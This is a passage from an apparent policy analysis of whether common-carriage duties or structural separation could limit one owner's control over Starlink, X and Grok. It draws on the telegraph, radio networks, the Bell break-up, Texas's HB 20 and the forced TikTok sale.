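Congress responded by requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, and the new venture's largest investors include a company led by an ally of the president. Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, finds it revealing that officials stopped worrying about the app once Trump had handed control to his friends. The sale has reduced the Chinese government's influence over the American app but may have increased the US government's.

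### Scale, combination and personal control

By scale, X and Grok are the smaller risk. In the Reuters Institute survey, 36% of respondents use Facebook for news and 30% use YouTube. If these users get half their news on the platform, as the earlier estimate assumed for X, the attention shares are 18% for Facebook and 15% for YouTube. Prat's index is then about 0.22 for Facebook and 0.18 for YouTube, compared with 0.064 for X. In the worst case, even without Instagram and WhatsApp, Zuckerberg could overcome a gap between two candidates more than three times as large as the gap Musk could overcome. Half is a high estimate for all three platforms, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual figures.

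Google and Meta also own both a model and a platform, on a much larger scale than SpaceX. If a common owner makes a feed and a chatbot more likely to share the same slant, far more people are exposed to that risk through Meta than through SpaceX. Unlike Google and Meta, SpaceX also owns a satellite network.

SpaceX differs from Google mainly in how much control one person has. Page and Brin can outvote Google's other shareholders only if they vote together, and neither is its chief executive. Zuckerberg's position is closer to Musk's, since he both runs Meta and controls its votes. But Musk is much more active in politics than the other three. He has spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 midterms, according to Passantino. He also writes about his political goals on the platform he controls, and has publicly promised to change a Grok answer he disliked.

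One way to tell the three kinds of risk apart is to ask what would have happened if the company had been smaller, had owned only one layer or had had no dominant shareholder. A small platform could not have done much harm by blocking news in Canada. Google's power over publishers depends on owning both the search engine and the model that uses their articles. The change to the *Post*'s opinion pages needed only an owner whom nobody could overrule. Starlink's speed limit in Ukraine depended on the network's scale and, if the reports about Musk are right, on his personal control, but not on X or Grok.

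One drawback of dispersing the votes is that shareholders who care only about profit may give in to a government sooner than a stubborn founder would. Trump sued Meta, X and YouTube in 2021 for suspending his accounts. After he returned to office, Meta settled for $25 million, X for about $10 million and YouTube for $24.5 million. Including Paramount's $16 million, four companies under different control paid about $75 million to a sitting president or to causes he chose. Having several owners protects the public from any one of them, but much less from a government that can pressure them all at once.

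## Common carriage: from the telegraph to Texas's social media law

Common carriage is a legal duty to serve all comers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination. It restricts what an owner may do but leaves the owner in place. English judges imposed early versions on ferrymen and innkeepers, and American lawmakers later extended the duty to railways, telegraphs and telephones. Since 2021 some judges and state legislatures have wanted to extend it to social platforms.

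### What a carrier has to do

A business becomes a common carrier by holding itself out to the public, which means offering its service to anyone. A bus company does this, but a firm that hires out its coaches to one football club under a negotiated contract does not. The carrier must then serve every customer who pays and follows the ordinary rules. Its rates must be just and reasonable, because otherwise it could turn away a critic by setting an absurd price.

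A carrier may not discriminate unjustly, but it can treat different kinds of traffic differently. American law has long let carriers sort messages into classes such as day, night, press and government, each with its own price. A telegraph company could offer newspapers a low rate as long as every newspaper could get it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is Common Carriage a Good Framework for Social Media Platforms?* (2022) argues that carriage has been about equality of access, and that people wrongly equate it with price regulation.

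A common carrier's duty applies whether or not a message is true. A telephone company, for example, must connect a liar's calls as promptly as anyone else's. Common carriage can limit an owner's power to decide who gets heard, but people may still hear many false claims.

### Western Union and the Associated Press

By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its major rivals and controlled more than 90% of the American telegraph business, according to Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation*. Few Americans sent telegrams, but nearly everyone who read a newspaper read telegraphed news. Most of it came from the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative whose member newspapers shared their dispatches.

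The two companies made an exclusive bargain. The AP sent its news only over Western Union's wires, and it forbade member newspapers to use another telegraph company or to support one in their columns. In return, Western Union gave AP dispatches low rates and priority over other messages, and for a time refused to carry competing news services. Western Union told one editor that AP news would cost $30 a week and a competitor's news $105. An existing AP member could block another newspaper in the same town from joining.

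Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* describes how the AP also protected Western Union from criticism in the nation's newspapers. When reformers proposed a telegraph run by the Post Office, Western Union could quote those newspapers as evidence that the public didn't want one.

Critics called the pair "a double-headed monopoly", but the network and the news source had no common owner. They had gained joint power by contract, so selling Starlink or X would not by itself prevent a similar arrangement.

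### How much the telegraph helped Hayes in 1876

In the 1876 presidential election, the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes trailed the Democrat Samuel Tilden by more than 250,000 votes, but the results in several Southern states were disputed. Months later Hayes took office with a majority of one electoral vote. Wu (2013), in *America's First Lesson in the Power and Peril of Concentrated Control*, an extract from a 2010 book on communications monopolies, says the Associated Press helped Hayes by praising him and leaving out his scandals, and that Western Union helped by secretly letting his campaign read his opponents' telegrams.

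The charge of slanted coverage is believable. William Henry Smith, the AP's main political operator, was a close friend of Hayes, and Lasar (2011) repeats the AP's nickname, "Hayessociated Press". But the effect of any slant on voters is unknown. Wang found that the arrival of telegraphed news from Washington in the 1840s raised turnout, but found little evidence that it changed the parties' shares of the vote. The AP and Western Union had not yet formed their alliance, so this is only limited evidence about 1876.

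Leaking telegrams would have been a worse abuse, but the accounts of it are modern retellings that disagree about who received what. Western Union kept a copy of every message, so anyone with a contact inside the company could see what others had written. Wu says the Hayes campaign received the Democrats' telegrams, while Lasar says they went to the AP's agent, whom he calls Henry Nash Smith. The History News Network says Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* to keep Hayes from conceding. The men involved were allies, so all of this could have happened.

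The Republicans also had reasons to fight on that didn't depend on a leak. The historian Hoogenboom writes in *Disputed Election* that the Republican politician Daniel Sickles had already telegraphed the doubtful states to urge vigilance. Encouraging reports came back, and the managing editor of the *Times* took the AP's latest dispatches to party headquarters. State boards with the power to throw out a county's votes settled the count. *American Heritage* reports that Republicans sent men south with bags of money and that Democrats tried to buy the boards too. The Democrats' attempts came to light when copies of their telegrams leaked from Western Union's files.

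Wu accepts that the network was only one factor. Western Union and the AP probably helped Hayes, but the surviving story doesn't show that he would have lost without them.

A duty to carry every news service at the same rate would have given newspapers more sources of news. It would not have made the AP fair to Tilden or kept his party's telegrams private. Privacy needed a separate rule. Congress had banned the surveillance of personal letters in 1792, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024). Telegram senders had Western Union's promise of confidentiality.

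### The laws of 1910 and 1934

Congress first tried to encourage competition with the Telegraph Act of 1866, which let companies run lines across public land if they agreed to act as carriers. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, considers the debate over the law a bold response to a monopoly larger than any the country had seen, even though the law itself is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. Western Union stayed dominant, and between 1870 and 1910 Congress considered 96 bills and resolutions about the company's alliance with the Associated Press.

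In 1910 Congress declared telegraph and telephone companies common carriers and put them under the commission that already regulated the railways. The Communications Act of 1934 moved them to a new agency, the FCC, and the act's carriage rules still apply to telephone calls.

These laws opened the wires to every news service but did not guarantee newspapers access to the AP. Its members could still obstruct local competitors until 1945, when the Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law, without treating the AP as a carrier.

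### The argument that platforms are carriers

*Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) describes how American internet policy long favoured neutrality for networks but left alone the services that run on them. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned that division in April 2021, in an opinion on a moot lawsuit over Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter. Twitter had since removed Trump altogether, and Thomas thought its power to do that was the larger problem. He argued that platforms resemble telephone companies because they carry other people's speech, offer their service to the public and have few large competitors. No other justice joined the opinion, which *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers* (Bhagwat, 2023) calls more of an essay.

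Thomas drew on *Bargaining for Free Speech* (2020) by the legal scholar Adam Candeub, who describes common carriage as a bargain in which the government gives a company privileges, such as protection from lawsuits, and the company accepts duties to the public in return. Section 230, a federal law, already shields platforms from most liability for what users post. Candeub thinks they got this protection without taking on the usual duties.

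Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, makes a more limited case, based on the worry that companies will turn economic power into political power. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers?*, he points out that the Postal Service could not constitutionally refuse to deliver Ku Klux Klan or anti-vaccine publications. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *My "Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?"*, he calls the argument for similar duties on platforms plausible "though far from open-and-shut". The argument covers hosting, meaning whether a user may have an account and post on it, but Volokh thinks platforms keep the right to choose which posts they recommend.

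Opponents reply that platforms have never offered to carry everything, since their terms have always banned some legal posts. Yoo's *What's in a Name?* (2024) reviews the traditional tests for a carrier, such as monopoly power and importance to the public. It concludes that the only sound test is holding out, meaning an offer to serve everyone, and that social media doesn't seem to meet it. But if that were the whole test, any company could escape the duty by announcing that it picks its customers. Reid thinks the common-carrier label settles very little. He would have lawmakers decide which companies a law covers and what it requires of them, and then ask whether the First Amendment allows it.

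### Texas's HB 20 and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Texas acted on the theory in 2021 with a law, HB 20, that declares the largest social platforms common carriers. It applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. These platforms may not remove or demote a post, or cut off its advertising money, because of its viewpoint. They must also explain removals, hear appeals and publish a report twice a year.

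Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law before it took effect. People Newspapers reported that he rejected the comparison with common carriers because platforms choose users and posts to express what kind of community they want. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed him in 2022. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the history of common carriage supported the law, but Reid points out that neither of the other two judges joined that part of his opinion. The Eleventh Circuit, ruling on a similar Florida law, held that platforms are not common carriers.

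On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice*. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not completed the necessary analysis. Because the companies had challenged the laws as a whole, they had to show that the unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The arguments had focused on feeds like Facebook's, and nobody had worked out what the laws would mean for services such as Gmail, Etsy or Uber, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

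Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, also said that compiling a feed is protected expression, much like editing a newspaper. She wrote that Texas's purpose was "to change the speech that will be displayed there" (quoted in Nightingale, *SCOTUS punts Texas social media content regulation case back to lower courts*). A state may not do that just because it thinks the mix of opinions is unbalanced.

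The majority did not decide whether platforms are common carriers. It also left open the case of a feed that responds only to what users do and applies no content standards of its own. This could matter for X, whose engineers say they have removed every hand-written rule about which posts are relevant. The more X presents its feed as just a prediction of what users will react to, the harder it is for X to defend the feed as its own speech. X would answer that it still chooses the weights and filters out spam and gore.

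HB 20 went back to Pitman's court. In August 2025 CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argued in its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that the law is invalid as a whole because it mainly regulates feeds. Judges elsewhere have used *Moody* against other state laws. In February 2026 a federal court in Virginia drew on *Moody* to block daily time limits for minors on social media, as DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) explains.

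Section 230 may be a further obstacle. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that Section 230 overrides part of another Texas law, which required platforms to monitor and filter what children see (Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law*, 2026). HB 20 requires platforms to leave posts up, so the ruling doesn't decide whether Section 230 overrides it too. But Section 230 also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith, and only Congress can change that protection.

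### The end of federal net neutrality

Net neutrality rules apply part of the duty of common carriage to internet providers, barring them from blocking, slowing or favouring lawful traffic because of its content or sender. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015, dropped them in 2018 and restored them in 2024, with each reversal coming after the presidency changed parties. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them down on January 2, 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*).

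The case depended on two definitions in the Communications Act. A "telecommunications service" moves information of the user's choosing between points the user picks, without changing its form or content, and whoever sells it is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability to do things like store or retrieve information, and whoever sells that can't be a common carrier. The FCC argued that a broadband company only provides the connection. The judges replied that giving customers the capability to retrieve videos from Netflix or posts from Facebook is enough to make broadband an information service.

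The FCC objected that a telephone call would then count as an information service too. The judges answered that a telephone company transmits what a speaker creates in the moment, while an internet user fetches data stored on a computer. This distinction fits a film on Netflix but is less convincing for a video call, where two people also create what they send in the moment.

Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, which is how both the 2015 rules and their repeal survived. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so the FCC can't simply reinterpret the law again. Law360's *In re* (2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case and that supporters of the rules decided not to appeal. Congress could still pass a new law. State net neutrality laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net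 Neutrality*.

### Starlink's legal status

The definition of broadband that the court considered covers service "by wire or radio", which includes satellites. Although the ruling doesn't mention Starlink, its ordinary internet service is therefore an information service under federal law, and SpaceX has no federal duty to carry all lawful traffic equally. California's net neutrality law covers fixed satellite service, but only for customers in the state.

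Mobile service falls under separate rules, with much the same result. A mobile company is a common carrier when it connects calls to the ordinary telephone network, but not when it sells mobile broadband. The FCC has also classified ordinary text messages as an information service since 2018. Starlink Mobile carries calls only through apps, so it currently seems to provide no common carriage. If its new satellites carry ordinary calls, the common carrier duty would apply to those calls, and would probably fall on the mobile operator that sells them unless SpaceX began to sell them itself.

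EU customers have more protection. A 2015 regulation requires every company that sells internet access to the public to treat all traffic equally, whatever its content, sender or destination. The rules apply to any technology, including Starlink and operators that resell its mobile service. A provider may manage traffic to deal with congestion or a security threat, or to obey the law, but not for commercial reasons. If Starlink slowed one newspaper's website in France, the French regulator could order it to stop.

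The EU rules are narrower than full common carriage. They don't fix prices or make a provider accept every customer, and SpaceX could decline to serve a region. They also apply only within the EU, so they don't protect Starlink users in Ukraine.

### Whether carriage would have barred the October 2026 limits

The American carriage rules would probably not have applied to the speed limits on Ukraine's terminals even if Starlink had been a common carrier. The Communications Act covers communications that begin or end in the United States, and those between a drone over Kharkiv and its pilot rarely do. Ukraine also used a service that the US government had bought for it under a negotiated contract, which resembles private carriage more than a service offered to the public on standard terms.

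If Congress extended the duty to both situations, whether the duty barred the limits would depend on who ordered them and why, which is still in dispute. SpaceX could defend a speed limit that it had published in advance and applied to every terminal in the same class, but it would have much more trouble defending one that it imposed overnight on a single country, under terms it had left unenforced for years. Carriers generally need the FCC's permission before they reduce service to a community, and Ukraine's army received no warning.

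The president could override a carriage duty in a war or national emergency, when the Communications Act lets him suspend the ordinary rules and take control of communications facilities. But he has to issue a proclamation first, and a private message from someone in the White House isn't one. A carriage duty would therefore have protected Ukraine against a decision made as a private favour, but not against one the president was willing to announce. Had the duty applied, the public might also know by now who gave the order, because the FCC can inspect a carrier's records.

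A duty to serve all comers would need exceptions, and these would give back some of the owner's discretion. Without them, SpaceX would have had to keep connecting the Russian terminals it cut off in February 2026. But if the law lets SpaceX refuse an enemy army, someone has to decide who the enemy is and which terminals it is using, and in a war zone SpaceX may well make those decisions.

### What neutral ranking on X could mean

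A telegraph company can send messages in the order they arrive. X has far more posts than anyone can read, so it has to put some ahead of others, and several ranking rules could be called neutral. In a hypothetical town arguing about a new bypass, each side has 100 accounts. Supporters each post three times a day and get two reactions per post, while opponents each post once a day and get eight. The table shows how three simple rules would divide readers' attention.

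| Rule | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Every post counts equally | 75% | 25% |
| Every reaction counts equally | 43% | 57% |
| Every account counts equally | 50% | 50% |

None of these rules depends on anyone's opinion of the bypass. A ban on viewpoint discrimination like Texas's seems to allow all of them, so an owner who wanted the bypass could choose the first rule without breaking the law. To stop him, a court would have to examine either his motives, which are hard to prove, or the results. A rule about results would require an official to decide how many sides there are and how much attention each deserves. That is easy enough in a two-sided dispute over a bypass, but not in coverage of a war or an epidemic.

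A hosting duty of the kind Volokh describes would avoid the problem. X would have to let people keep their accounts and let followers find their posts, but it could still recommend whatever it liked. This would protect critics from being banned but do little about the For You feed, where Musk has the most influence over what people see.

A more practical rule would require X to apply the same published formula to everyone, including its owner. X could still sell extra visibility, as it has done with subscriptions, but only on the same terms for all users. The rule would ban a secret multiplier for Musk's posts and a penalty for links to a competitor. The Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that equality of access online amounts to a transparency requirement. X has already published its working weights, so the main new requirement would be an outside check that it uses them. The feed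 could still tilt to the right if the tilt comes from how people react.

### Equal access to Grok and neutral answers

Equal access to Grok is fairly simple to define. SpaceX would have to sell the model to a newspaper that attacks Musk at the same price and speed as to one that praises him. It couldn't close a critic's account for asking awkward questions, though it could refuse to help anyone build a bomb. Developers who build products on Grok would gain some security. But equal access wouldn't correct a slanted model, because every customer would get the same slant.

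A telephone company has done its job if the words that come out match the words that went in. Neutrality is much harder to define for Grok's answers, because Grok writes the words itself and there is no original to compare them with.

The model could refuse political questions, as Grok mostly did in one version of Convovo's election test. Refusal treats the parties alike, but voters learn nothing from it, and somebody has to decide whether a question about vaccines or petrol prices is political. The model could instead give each side equal space. This suits a dispute over tax rates, but it would have required Grok to present Holocaust denial as one of two respectable views, which is close to the error it made in May 2025.

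SpaceX already calls Grok "truth-seeking", and a rule could require an AI model's answers to follow the evidence. But people who disagree about a war usually disagree about the evidence too, so they would still argue about whether the answers followed it.

Auditors can at least test for double standards by inventing two senators with identical records but different parties and checking whether Grok describes one more kindly. This would catch some crude favouritism, but it works less well for real politicians, because their records differ and an accurate model should describe them differently.

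The US government has tried to define neutrality. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should avoid, a choice many of the administration's opponents would not call neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but a carriage law with the same definition would affect what the public reads.

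### Owners' speech rights

Owners object that deciding what to publish is speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. The newspaper in that case dominated its city, but the Court did not think this justified the law. *Moody* applies similar reasoning to social media feeds. Courts have not settled whether Grok's answers are SpaceX's speech. If they decide that they are, a law dictating those answers would face at least as much difficulty.

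The Court does allow some laws that require companies to carry other people's speech. In 1997 it upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the aim was to keep those stations in business rather than to promote their opinions. Lawmakers therefore have more room to impose such duties if they can show a reason unrelated to viewpoint. Calling a company a "carrier" helps them less, and Yoo argues that the label plays no significant role in deciding what the First Amendment permits.

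The objection is weakest for Starlink, which moves data that it mostly can't read and didn't choose. A federal appeals court rejected the objection when it upheld the 2015 net neutrality rules. But Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, argued in dissent that internet providers have editorial rights.

### The loss of moderation

HB 20 might force platforms to keep posts that most of their users hate. Its supporters deny that it would end bans on hate speech and extremism, but that outcome is plausible according to a September 2022 article reproduced by TechYes. The law has exceptions for illegal posts and specific threats, but praise for a massacre can be legal, and a platform that removed it while keeping condemnations would be treating two viewpoints differently.

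A platform could comply with Texas's law by banning the whole subject, but that would also remove reports from the scene and appeals for missing relatives, which would harm public knowledge more than most moderation mistakes do. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires X to reduce risks, which might mean demoting posts that Texas wants it to treat equally. X would probably then show different feeds in Texas and the EU.

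Starlink has little moderation to lose. It doesn't sort through its customers' posts, so a carriage duty would not fill anyone's screen with abuse.

### The power of whoever enforces the rule

A carriage duty gives officials influence over the channels it covers. Texas's HB 20 lets the state attorney general sue platforms, and the attorney general is an elected politician who may have opinions about which posts deserve protection. The FCC would enforce a federal duty. The president appoints its members, and its position on net neutrality has changed with the party in power.

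Regulators can influence speech without issuing an order. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action against broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's programme off the air within hours. It returned six days later. Broadcasters are not common carriers, but they need FCC licences, as does SpaceX. A president friendly with Musk could ignore violations by X, and a hostile one could threaten Starlink to change what X promotes.

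Neutrality rules also don't usually bind the government that writes them. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and required internet providers to block them. The EU's open internet rules, which were already in force, allowed this because they make an exception for blocking that the law requires. There were strong arguments for the ban, but a government with worse reasons could use the same exception.

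The danger is smaller when a breach leaves a clear record. If SpaceX disconnected one paying newsroom and kept serving the shop next door, its network logs would record the disconnection and a judge could read them. A regulator that accused X of being unfair to conservatives would have no such record and could largely decide for itself what fairness meant.

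## Structural separation: from radio networks to the Bell break-up and Google

A common carrier keeps all its businesses, and someone has to check how it treats each customer. Structural separation goes further by forbidding a company to own two lines of business, or by making it sell one, so that a regulator no longer has to watch for one business secretly favouring the other. American authorities have applied this remedy to radio networks, newspapers and telephone companies, partly to preserve a variety of news and opinion.

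### The rules that created ABC

In the late 1930s the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) ran two national radio networks, called Red and Blue, and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) ran a third. Together the two companies controlled more than 85% of the country's night-time transmitting power. Their contracts barred many local stations from taking another network's programmes. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS stations in towns with no other station. NBC and CBS enforced their contracts, so thousands of people couldn't hear the games.

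The FCC responded in 1941 with its chain broadcasting rules. It had no direct authority over networks, so it acted through the stations it licensed. It would refuse a licence to a station whose contract kept it from airing other networks' programmes, or to a station affiliated with a company that ran two networks.

The Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two in *NBC v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that there weren't enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government had to choose among applicants and could prefer those who would serve the public better. He added that choosing applicants by their political views would have been a different case.

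NBC sold the Blue network that year for $8 million to Edward Noble, who had made his fortune from Life Savers sweets. The network became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). Before approving the sale, the FCC's chairman pressed Noble about the network's refusal to sell airtime to labour unions, and Noble promised to keep an open mind. The chairman's pressure probably helped the unions, but it also gave an official a say in what a network would broadcast.

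A third owner sometimes gave the public more coverage. In 1954 ABC televised all of the Senate's hearings on Joseph McCarthy's dispute with the Army, while NBC stopped after a few days and CBS showed none of them live. ABC's decision was partly financial, because it had few daytime programmes to lose.

The FCC dropped most of the rules for radio in 1977, when there were far more stations. Congress relaxed the ban on owning two television networks in 1996, keeping it mainly for mergers among the four largest.

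### One owner for the newspaper and the station

In 1975 the FCC barred companies from acquiring both a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. It let most existing pairs continue, but ordered sales in 16 places where one owner had close to a local monopoly.

The commission had little evidence of harm. Its own study found that television stations owned by local newspapers broadcast slightly more local news than other stations. The Supreme Court still upheld the ban without dissent in 1978, accepting the commission's view that it was "unrealistic to expect true diversity" from a newspaper and a station with the same owner. That reasoning is close to Baker's distribution principle. It also implies that a rule separating Grok from X wouldn't need evidence that Musk had slanted both.

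Politicians could also turn the ban against an owner they disliked. In December 1987 Congress stopped the FCC from extending temporary waivers, when only Rupert Murdoch's company held any. Senator Edward Kennedy had backed the measure, and Murdoch's *Boston Herald* was one of Kennedy's fiercest critics. A federal appeals court struck the measure down in 1988 because it singled out one owner, but Murdoch had already sold the *New York Post*. He bought it back in 1993 with the FCC's permission.

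The FCC repealed the ban in 2017. It argued that the internet had given people many more sources and that struggling newspapers might benefit from a broadcaster's investment. The Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 2021. The argument about new sources is weaker for people who find all those sources through one company's feed.

### The Bell break-up

By the 1970s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), known as the Bell System, owned most of the country's local telephone service, nearly all of its long-distance service and the factories that made AT&T's equipment. A long-distance competitor such as MCI had to reach customers through Bell's local lines, so Bell could connect it late or badly, or overcharge it. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974.

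In 1982, Judge Harold Greene approved a settlement to break up AT&T. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019), the best-known recent case for separation, quotes his view that the alternative was a company "restrained by neither regulation nor true competition". On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones. The decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services because they could still abuse their local monopolies.

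As competition grew, AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to under 60% in roughly a decade. Prices also fell, partly because of changes in FCC charges. In 1996 Congress replaced the decree with a law that let local and long-distance companies enter each other's markets under certain conditions. Much of the old system then reunited. One of the seven regional companies, by then called SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took the AT&T name.

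The new AT&T bought Time Warner, the owner of CNN, in 2018. The Justice Department tried to stop the deal, but the courts found that it hadn't proved harm to competition. For nearly four years, a company descended from the Bell System owned both a major news channel and a national telephone and internet network.

### Why the court kept AT&T out of publishing

Greene had tried to prevent this kind of combination in 1982. Newspapers expected that people would soon read news and classified advertisements on screens at home, and they feared that AT&T would publish its own over lines that its competitors also needed. The proposed settlement allowed this, but Greene made his approval conditional on barring AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

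He defined electronic publishing broadly, as any information that AT&T had written, collected or edited, or in which it had a financial interest, and that it sent electronically to outside customers. A few existing services, such as the time and the weather, were exempt. AT&T could still carry everyone else's publications and publish its own over other companies' lines.

Greene was partly concerned about competition, because AT&T could give its own news priority over a competitor's and could learn from the traffic which of the competitor's services were popular. He also relied on the First Amendment's goal of giving the public information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1945 decision against the Associated Press. AT&T had published very little, so he was acting on the risk of slanted news, not a record of it.

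The ban was temporary because Greene expected competing networks to make AT&T's lines less essential. They did, and he lifted the ban in 1989. Its effect on the diversity of information is almost impossible to measure, because most of the home-screen services of the 1980s failed for other reasons.

Greene's definition fits SpaceX well. Grok writes its answers, Grokipedia is a collection of articles, and the For You feed is a selection compiled by X's software. A literal copy of his ban would stop Starlink from carrying any of them. That would undermine the aim of protecting public knowledge, because a village with no other connection would lose X altogether. A modern version would have to restrict who owns the services and let the network carry them.

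The comparison with AT&T also depends on location. AT&T carried most American long-distance traffic, but Starlink has a similar position only where no other connection works.

Congress passed a similar rule in 1984, barring telephone companies from selling video programming to customers in their own service areas. Several federal courts held in the 1990s that the ban violated the companies' freedom of speech, mainly because less restrictive rules could have protected competition. Congress repealed the ban in 1996. A law that kept SpaceX from publishing would probably meet the same objection.

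### Khan's case for separation

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, wants to revive these remedies for digital platforms. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own goods there, so other merchants depend on a company that competes with them. Khan calls this a conflict of interest that a platform can exploit to entrench itself and stifle innovation. The platform can rank its own products first and study the merchants' sales to decide what to copy.

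A rule against discrimination leaves that conflict in place. The regulator has to find each abuse inside software that the platform controls and keeps changing, much as the FCC had to examine Bell's technical excuses. Separation removes the motive for abuse, so the regulator has less to supervise. Khan also finds that lawmakers intended earlier separations to serve media diversity and the resilience of systems as well as fair competition.

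Khan's argument applies to some parts of SpaceX more than others. The clearest conflict of interest is in rockets, because SpaceX launches satellites for companies that compete with Starlink. X has a smaller conflict when it hosts a competing fact-checking bot alongside Grok. Starlink and X don't compete with each other's customers in any obvious way, so Khan's main argument gives little reason to separate them. Her point about media diversity still applies.

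### Separating AI's layers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies similar ideas to the AI supply chain. It divides the chain into layers, including chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and finds concentration within and across them. A company that rents computing power to other developers while selling its own model could favour that model or raise competitors' costs. Separation would keep it from operating in both layers. The paper also discusses duties to serve all customers equally and publicly owned alternatives.

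SpaceX already has this conflict, because it rents computers to Anthropic while Grok competes with Claude. The scheme fits Starlink less well, because AI developers don't depend on satellite internet.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several forms of separation: keeping cloud companies out of AI models, making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or keeping model developers out of related markets. Only the last might separate Grok from X.

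On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a framework that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and chartered companies couldn't take part in search or social media, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her office says the aim is to ensure that AI "isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses" (Swenson (2026), in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). On December 1, Jayapal confirmed that Amazon's cloud division would have to give up either its infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

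Under the framework, SpaceX would apparently have to separate Grok from X and the data centres. But the framework isn't yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". It would also require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more, which would give politicians great influence over companies whose models answer questions about those politicians.

### What separation can cost

Integration can save money and avoid disputes. After the Bell break-up in 1984, an American with a faulty telephone might have to work out whether the local company, the long-distance company or the maker of the handset was responsible. SpaceX's claim that integration makes it more efficient is strongest for rockets and satellites, and weaker for Starlink and X, which would work much the same with separate owners.

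A ban can also remove the reason to build a network. The Radio Corporation of America launched NBC in 1926 largely so that people would have something to hear on the radios it sold. If the government had forbidden a manufacturer to own a network, national broadcasting might have arrived later. Starlink might not exist if SpaceX had needed another company's rockets. But Starlink now makes a large profit and no longer needs that help.

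The line between the separated businesses is hard to draw and maintain. X's recommender is an AI model adapted from an early version of Grok, so a law that barred social platforms from owning AI would leave X without a ranking system. The law would have to distinguish a model that writes answers from one that predicts likes, and a future product might do both. Maintaining the line was difficult in the Bell case too, where the companies spent years asking Greene for exceptions to the decree. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, treats this problem of administration as one that most advocates of break-ups have neglected.

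A layer can also become competitive before a court has finished dividing it. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman describes how the small Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat the American leaders' models with a fraction of their resources. More owners also don't guarantee better information, because several independent platforms could all promote whatever makes people angry. In *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law as a Solution*, Lakier warns against relying on antimonopoly law alone to repair public debate online.

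### The law that forced a sale of TikTok

Congress has shown that it can force a change of ownership at a very large platform. A law signed in April 2024 required app stores and hosting companies to stop supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American operations by January 19, 2025. The law treated an app as foreign-controlled if owners from China or another listed country held at least 20%. It also barred any continuing cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm.

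The government justified the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on about 170 million Americans and to secretly change what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It relied on the data collection argument alone and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

Only the second reason concerns narrative control, and the Court did not endorse it. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The case therefore gives little support to a law forcing Musk to sell X because of how he might rank posts. Musk is also an American citizen, so the argument about a foreign adversary doesn't apply.

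Enforcement depended on one person, President Trump, who postponed the deadline several times. The new American venture took control a year late.

### Why Google kept Chrome

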